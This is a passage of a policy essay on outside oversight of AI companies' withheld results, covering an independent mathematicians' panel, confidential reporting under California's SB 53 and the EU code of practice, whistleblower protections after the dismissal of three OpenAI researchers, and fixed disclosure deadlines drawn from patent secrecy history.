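An outside panel can read what the public can't, but it needs independence, information and some influence over the decision. AGMAI has independence. OpenAI had approached some of the group's future members about an advisory board, and they set up their own group instead. Members take no payment and may publish their advice. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they signed nothing limiting what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

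AGMAI has no power to make a company follow its advice. After more than 600 people answered its survey, it recommended in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that companies publish significant results as soon as possible, along with the prompts, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model had failed to solve. It also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts a week later but kept using its private models. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request.

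Hairer had warned that it would be naive to think the companies would not use the panel's words for publicity. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* notes that the panel does not advise OpenAI on how fast to proceed.

The Yang–Mills physicists, by contrast, controlled the release and used that control to keep the proof secret. Public criticism, including AGMAI's, seems to have changed their minds. Critics could apply this pressure because they knew the document existed and because nobody could tell them that reading it was dangerous. A panel reviewing a dangerous secret would face much less such pressure, so it would need members with no stake in the decision and rules about when to release the secret.

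### Reports to regulators

Companies can also report to officials in confidence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both rely partly on this.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that sign it, as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act |
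| What officials receive | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months | A safety report on each of the most capable models that a company puts on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risks |

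SB 53 is better suited to withheld models because it covers the risks of using them inside the company. It also lets a company remove trade secrets or dangerous details from its published documents, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then compare the stated reasons with the removed text to see whether they were a pretext.

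It is too early to say how well either system works. Officials receive much of the information in confidence, and California's yearly public summaries of incidents begin only in 2027. Neither system was designed for discoveries, so a company could probably comply with both without telling anyone about a proof or a weakness in encryption.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can see things their company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks if they tell the authorities, or responsible people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger. It does not give them a general right to send documents to outside researchers.

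A dispute at OpenAI shows why that limit matters. News emerged on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. They replied that they had acted within their duties and that the dismissals were terrible for their remaining colleagues, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

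All three had publicly called for slower development or warned about safety in September. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* reports that OpenAI denied dismissing them for this and said it agreed with the main principle of their letter to the board, that people should remain able to monitor the most advanced models. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs some rules about sensitive files, particularly when foreign governments want to steal them. But if employees fear dismissal for talking to reviewers, the reviewers will hear only what management wants to tell them.

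### Fixed dates for disclosure

Every secrecy order in Gross's study had someone who could have acted to end it early, but few did. One agency could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. An official of the time described a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave the orders in place. Reviewers might get into trouble for releasing a dangerous invention, but not for keeping a harmless one secret.

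In August 1945 the new head of the Patent Office, Casper Ooms, got the agencies to agree that all secrecy orders would end on 30 November unless an agency asked for an exception. Fewer than 800 were left by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made a weaker version of this rule permanent. It limits each order to one year unless an agency asks to renew it, and it gives inventors a right of appeal. Renewals can still keep an invention secret for decades. Two wartime applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

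Project Zero's deadlines for software flaws work similarly, since a company that wants more time has to finish the repair or explain the delay. AI companies could set dates for reviewing what they withhold, and publish a salted hash of the full document now so that nobody could change it unnoticed. For the encryption weaknesses, they could promise to reveal the affected methods first and the attack itself only after most organisations had switched. An outside reviewer should have to approve any extension, because the company can always find a reason to wait.
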